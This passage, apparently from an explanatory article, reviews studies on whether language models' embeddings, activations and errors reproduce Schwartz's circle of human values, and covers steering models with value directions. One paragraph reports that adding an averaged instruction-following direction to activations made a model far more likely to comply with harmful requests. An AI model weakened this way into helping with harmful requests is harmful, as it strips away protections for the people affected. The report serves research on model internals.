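None of these embeddings can rank the values. A person's average rating for hedonism shows how much she resembles people who want a good time. The average of the 4,096 numbers for hedonism can't be interpreted this way, because none of those numbers measures importance.

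The PVQ-RR is freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data, perhaps alongside papers that sort its items into values and draw the circle. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but don't think it matters much. They argue that they gave the models no hint that they wanted to reconstruct Schwartz's values, and that their best model is only moderately large and performs well on many other tasks. Neither point rules out memorisation, since a model can give similar embeddings to sentences that often appeared together in its training data, even without a hint. Newly written items for the same 19 values would be a better check.

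### Why the average has to be subtracted

Schwartz's theory requires negative correlations between opposite values, but without step 2, almost no pair of items would have one. The items are all short English sentences about what matters to somebody, and most have the same grammar. Embeddings reflect these shared features, so every item looks similar to every other, whatever value it describes.

An invented example with three numbers per item shows the effect. The first number stands for what the items have in common and the other two for what distinguishes them:

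| Item about | Embedding | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Kindness | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Obedience | 3, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Status | 3, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |

The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity and, like a correlation, runs from −1 to 1. Before the subtraction, neighbours such as freedom and kindness have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, and opposites such as freedom and obedience have a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8. Afterwards, neighbours have a cosine of 0 and opposites have a cosine of −1. The subtraction also spreads out the similarities in real embeddings. On a personality questionnaire, the correlations between items covered a range of 0.23 in Linq-Embed-Mistral's raw embeddings and 0.92 after the subtraction.

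The arithmetic is the same as centring, with positions in the list taking the place of respondents. The subtraction therefore creates some slightly negative correlations automatically, but it can't determine which values end up opposite each other.

### Directions inside a model

Embedding models do not write answers, so chatbots may organise values differently. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looked for value directions in chatbots' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes or writes text. The study's main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, computes 3,584 of these numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

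The researchers took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had the model answer them both with no instruction about values and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. It agreed with human annotators on 91.5 percent of a sample of 300 judgements.

They averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer and calculated, for each value and condition,

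value direction = average activations of answers that express the value − average activations of answers that do not

This gave two directions for each value, one for unprompted and one for prompted expression. The researchers split each pair into a shared component, which points in roughly the same direction as both, and a difference component at right angles to it.

They then fitted a plane to the ten shared components. At layer 14 of the main model, it explained 72.5 percent of the variance, compared with about 22 percent expected for ten unrelated directions. The values clustered on this plane into Schwartz's four broader groups.

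The 72.5 percent shows that the ten components lie close to a plane, but not that they form a circle on it or that the circle is in the right order. An appendix to the paper tests the arrangement with a Procrustes comparison against the theoretical circle. Converted to the mismatch score, its results are:

| Model | Four groups: shared components | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared components | Ten values: random directions | Ten values: shuffled labels |
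|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The evidence for the full circle of ten values is weak. The main model's mismatch of 0.71 is only slightly better than that of random directions, and the other two models do no better than random directions. The four broader groups fit more closely, but four points have only three possible circular orders, so a good match is much more likely by chance. The intervals for the shared components and the random directions also overlap in the other two models.

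The difference components show no circle, and two dimensions explain much less of their variance. A related result suggests this is because the components barely distinguish between values. When the researchers subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, so what an instruction adds is partly the same for every value. Adding the average of these differences to a model's activations made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests, so the difference seems to concern obedience to instructions more than any one value.

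Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the arrangement with a larger set of values and methods. They used 20 values, the usual 19 plus objectivity, and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. For every pair of values, they compared the cosine between the two directions with the cosine that an evenly spaced circle predicts. They also subtracted the average direction first, as in the embedding study. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, before and after instruction tuning:

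| Method | How it finds a direction | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Contrasts activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Contrasts activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Contrasts activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Contrasts activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| None (raw activations) | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | Optimises the output | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Optimises the output | 0.11 | 0.06 |
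| COLD-Steer | Optimises the output | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Methods that compare activations for contrasting answers recover part of the circle, but methods that search for any change that produces the desired output do not, even though they influence the model's answers about as well. A direction can therefore make a model express a value without being correctly related to the directions for other values. The coefficients are also lower in instruction-tuned models, the versions most people use.

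The p-values that Abootorabi and colleagues report, some below one in a trillion, overstate the certainty because the calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, although each value belongs to 19 of them. On the other hand, the comparison assumes equal spacing around the circle, which Schwartz's theory does not require, so a model with the right order but uneven gaps would score below 1.

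### What steering does to priorities

Researchers can use a value direction to change a model's answers. This is known as steering. During each answer, they add a multiple of the direction v to the activations a:

steered a = a + αv

A larger α has a stronger effect but eventually damages the model's general abilities. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, steering the main model towards a value raised its score for that value on Schwartz's questionnaires by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale with the unprompted direction and 2.44 with the prompted one. Values that a model already rated highly rose less, partly because their scores were already closer to the top of the scale.

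These averages cover only the value that the researchers steered towards, so they don't show whether its opposites fell. The study has some evidence on this from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that measures how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Steering towards power raised power-seeking by 6.6 percent with the unprompted direction and 11.3 percent with the prompted one. Steering towards benevolence lowered it by 3.2 and 3.1 percent, respectively. Schwartz's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence covers only one pair of opposed values in one model.

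Abootorabi and colleagues report the same pattern more generally. With methods whose directions match the circle better, steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and suppressed opposing ones. Whether steering weakens opposing values therefore depends on how researchers find the direction.

Steering also suggests that the ranking and the circle can come apart inside a model. This is an inference from how the method works, since neither study tests it. Researchers extract the directions once, from the unsteered model, and adding one of them later does not change the angles between them. A gain of about two points, however, is enough to move a value several places up the ranking. Even if the researchers recalculated a direction at the same layer from the same answers, the added vector would cancel out:

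(average when expressed + αv) − (average when not expressed + αv) = average when expressed − average when not expressed

Raising every respondent's score on a value leaves the correlations unchanged for the same reason. If the steered model wrote new answers, though, directions calculated from those answers might differ.

### Which values models confuse

If a model has learned how the values relate in meaning, it should tend to mistake a value for one of its neighbours and rarely for an opposite. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The models had to name the value each text expressed, so their own preferences were irrelevant.

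The 20 models in the main analysis named the right value 68.3 percent of the time and included it in their first three choices 89.2 percent of the time. To find out what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The shuffling did not change the number of errors for each value or how often the model gave each wrong answer.

| Wrong answer | Share of 6,153 errors | Expected by chance |
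|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| The opposite value | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Any other value | 42.7% | 64.8% |

Models choose neighbours about twice as often as chance predicts. But the circle explains only part of the pattern, because the distance between two values is the same in both directions and many of the confusions are one-sided. The models labelled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts as universalism. In most of the cases the researchers examined closely, the models mistook a text about everyone's welfare for one about care for particular people. Stimulation and hedonism were the exception, with similar rates of confusion in both directions (18.2 and 14.5 percent). These two values also lie closer together on the embedding map than on the human one, so their descriptions may be hard to tell apart.

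Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. Two other language models chose the labels treated as correct, and two people then labelled each text independently. Both people agreed with the models' label for only 61.1 percent of the texts. The eight most robust confusions remained when Chetvergov and colleagues used only those texts. However, all the texts were in Russian and the prompt named the values without defining them, so other languages or fuller instructions could produce different errors.

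### Does meaning explain the circle?

The embedding and recognition results suggest that a model may only need to know what the items mean for its answers to form a circle. Suppose a model answering as a persona rates each item by how closely its meaning matches the persona's description. Its scores would follow the cosine model from earlier, but with the same general importance for every value, so the model would have no priorities of its own. If the personas were spread evenly around the circle, the answers would still form a perfect circle, but all the values would tie in the ranking. Value anchoring produces personas that are close to evenly spread.

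This explanation also fits the poor maps that models produced without personas, since nothing made those runs lean towards different values.

The best anchored maps were much closer to the human map than the best embedding map was, so the embeddings do not show that meaning alone explains the match. Chatbots may capture the meaning of the items better than an embedding model does, or they may have learned something else about people, such as which kinds of people hold which values.

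One reply is that people's answers may partly reflect the meaning of the items too. Someone who has just agreed that freedom matters to her may agree with a similar item because the two items mean nearly the same thing. Pellert and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Arnulf and colleagues on how the meaning of survey items shapes survey statistics in organisational research.

Humility has the lowest Cronbach's alpha in people and in all five embedding models. Across the 19 values, the alphas for people and for Linq-Embed-Mistral correlate at 0.81, or 0.70 without humility, as calculated from the paper's published table. People therefore tend to answer the three items for a value more consistently when the items are closer in meaning. This is some evidence that wording causes the consistency, but it isn't proof, because items with similar meanings also measure more similar goals.

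Meaning and motivation are also hard to separate because embeddings come from patterns in human writing. People who want freedom often want novelty too, and they write about the two together. The circle in the language may therefore reflect the circle in people's motives. If so, a model that has learned only the language has still learned something real about human values, though it has learned about people's priorities rather than its own.

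Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help separate the two in people. The study of everyday acts described earlier found the circle in acts that people chose freely, where it should not appear if it reflected only the wording of the items. A model would need a similar test that uses no wording from the questionnaire.

Another test could calculate embeddings and collect persona answers from the same model, then look at the pairs of values where the embeddings and the human correlations differ most. Embeddings leave 45 percent of the variance in the human correlations unexplained. Some of that is noise, but some probably reflects relations that the wording does not reveal. If the persona answers follow the embeddings on those pairs, meaning is the better explanation. If they follow the human data, the model has learned more about people than it could infer from the items alone, although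 it could have learned this from published research on the questionnaire.

Neither result would show that the model has priorities of its own. To test for them, researchers could train a model to favour security using only examples of choices, without naming or describing any value, and then test it on unrelated choices. If it also began to favour conformity and avoid novelty, the circle would describe how its priorities change, and knowledge of the items alone could not explain that change.
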